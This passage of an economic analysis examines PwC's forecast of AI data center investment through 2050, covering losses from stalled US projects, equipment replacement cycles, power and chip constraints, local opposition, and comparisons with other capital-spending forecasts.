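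If all the stalled projects were valued that way, $68 billion would pay for the buildings of 6.8 gigawatts of data centers. Equipping them once would bring the total cost to between $330 billion and $390 billion. Three rounds of equipment at those prices would cost $12 to $14 per dollar of construction, close to PwC's figure of $12.

PwC's figure allows a rough estimate of how much investment would be lost over the life of the projects if nobody ever built them or substitutes for them. If the $68 billion covers only construction, the loss would be $68 billion of buildings and about $816 billion of equipment, or 5.9 percent of the US forecast. If the $68 billion already includes the first set of equipment, and construction makes up 30 percent of it as in PwC's figures for 2026, the loss would be about $265 billion, or 1.8 percent.

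Both results are too high, because many of the projects are only delayed and some that developers abandon will reappear elsewhere. No reliable figure exists for the share that will never be built. If it were a quarter, the loss would be 0.4 to 1.5 percent of the US forecast. Some of the equipment might also date from after 2050, which would lower those percentages further.

So one quarter's disputes might permanently remove around 1 percent of the investment that PwC expects in the United States by 2050. The table's 1.3 percent is close to this because its errors partly cancel out. It counts two quarters of disputes, leaves out decades of replacement equipment and treats every delay as a loss.

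Delays also reduce total spending, even if developers eventually build everything. In PwC's chip scenario, annual spending falls to about half the central forecast by 2030, then recovers to 8 percent above it by 2050. Total spending over the whole period is still about $6 trillion lower, because the recovery is too late and too small to make up for the lost years. Similarly, a data center that opens two years late gets its first equipment two years late, and may go through one fewer round of replacements before 2050.

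### How the forecast handles power, chips and opposition

PwC calls power the "binding constraint" on data centers in every region. Electricity prices and power-line losses help determine each country's share, but none of the scenarios shows how the total would change if power plants and transmission lines arrived late. PwC says only that the forecast depends on how quickly and reliably electricity can reach data centers.

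PwC tested chip supply more directly. The forecast's press release, *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (PwC, 2026), says disrupted trade could cut world investment by nearly 20 percent. In this scenario, export controls between the United States and China rise to the level of an all-out trade war and stay there. Spending in the Americas would fall from $16.5 trillion to $13.8 trillion. This is a smaller percentage loss than in any other major region, because American companies have better access to chips.

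PwC discusses local opposition in its commentary but apparently doesn't include it in its model. It lists "policy certainty and community consent" as one of five forces that will decide where the money goes, and says they can block projects the market expects to be completed. But PwC names only six of the model's 11 variables, and none of the six measures consent. They are electricity prices, line losses, the presence of large cloud companies, semiconductor trade, exports of computing services and cybersecurity.

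Local opposition could still affect the forecast indirectly. The pipeline analysis may leave out projects that developers have already canceled, and PwC says that countries with binding planning limits are at a disadvantage. But Oxford Economics set world demand before dividing it among countries, so a weaker US position would mainly send capacity abroad rather than reduce the world total. A project's move from Virginia to Texas wouldn't change the forecast, because the model works with whole countries.

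PwC's description of American policy also looks dated. PwC credits "facilitative state-level policy" with extending the US lead, although New York had paused permits for large data centers in July and Texas had stopped new grid connections in August. Its example of a ban on new data centers is Amsterdam's, from 2025. In the trade press, Data Center Frontier's *PwC Maps $31.6 Trillion AI Data Center Buildout Through 2050* gives political limits on building more weight, listing "the political permission to build" among the resources running short.

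### Do the assumptions hold up?

The assumption about how often equipment is replaced matters most, because equipment makes up so much of the total. Replacing $1 trillion of equipment every five years costs $200 billion a year. Replacing it every three years would cost $333 billion a year, and every eight years, $125 billion.

The evidence on how long equipment lasts is mixed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, generally gives its servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years, which is the top of PwC's range. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* cites a Google architect who put the service life of a data center's AI chips at one to three years. Alphabet's figure is an accounting estimate, and a company may keep old chips for easier work or replace working ones because newer chips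 use less power. Four to six years is a reasonable middle estimate, but nobody has yet run AI chips on this scale long enough to confirm it.

PwC's split between equipment and buildings is easier to check. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centers, close to PwC's 70 and 30 percent for 2026.

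PwC's starting point of $800 billion looks too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone plan capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. Some of that pays for things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses, but PwC's figure also has to cover Oracle, Chinese companies, governments and everyone else. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion this year and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). PwC doesn't expect worldwide spending to reach $1.1 trillion until 2030.

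Other forecasts for the rest of the decade vary widely:

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | Total over about five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | $0.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion | About $4.7 trillion |
| Bank of America | $1 trillion | $2.93 trillion | About $10 trillion |
| Dell'Oro | – | Over $3 trillion | – |
| JPMorgan | – | – | About $5.5 trillion |
| JLL | – | – | Up to $3 trillion |

The PwC and Bank of America totals assume steady growth between the years for which each firm published figures. The Dell'Oro figure comes from ServerNews' *Капитальные затраты на дата-центры превысят $3 трлн к 2030 году* (2026), and JLL's comes from Peck's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. JPMorgan's figure, from TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026), appears to be a cumulative total up to 2030.

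Chip prices explain part of the gap, because Dell'Oro raised its forecast partly in response to scarce and expensive memory chips, while PwC assumes no sharp change in chip prices. Inflation explains little of it. Even 3 percent a year would raise PwC's 2030 figure only from $1.1 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. PwC's near-term figures are lower than most of the others, which is some evidence that it didn't exaggerate them to impress clients.

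But high spending now doesn't guarantee high spending in 2050. PwC's forecast needs AI revenue to keep growing for decades, and the companies are already spending faster than their businesses bring in cash. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. JPMorgan expects debt to finance about $4.1 trillion of its $5.5 trillion. If lenders lost confidence, spending could fall by much more than local opposition has removed so far.

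The companies' plans show little sign that opposition has reduced their spending. Between January and July 2026, the four largest raised their combined plans for the year by roughly $90 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside companies were late in delivering data center capacity. It didn't say whether power, equipment or local opposition caused the delays.

Rising costs will also make Data Center Watch's future dollar totals harder to interpret. If developers include equipment in the values they announce, higher chip prices will raise the value of the same campus, and the stalled total could rise even if opposition does not. The number of projects and their planned megawatts would be better measures of the trend in opposition.
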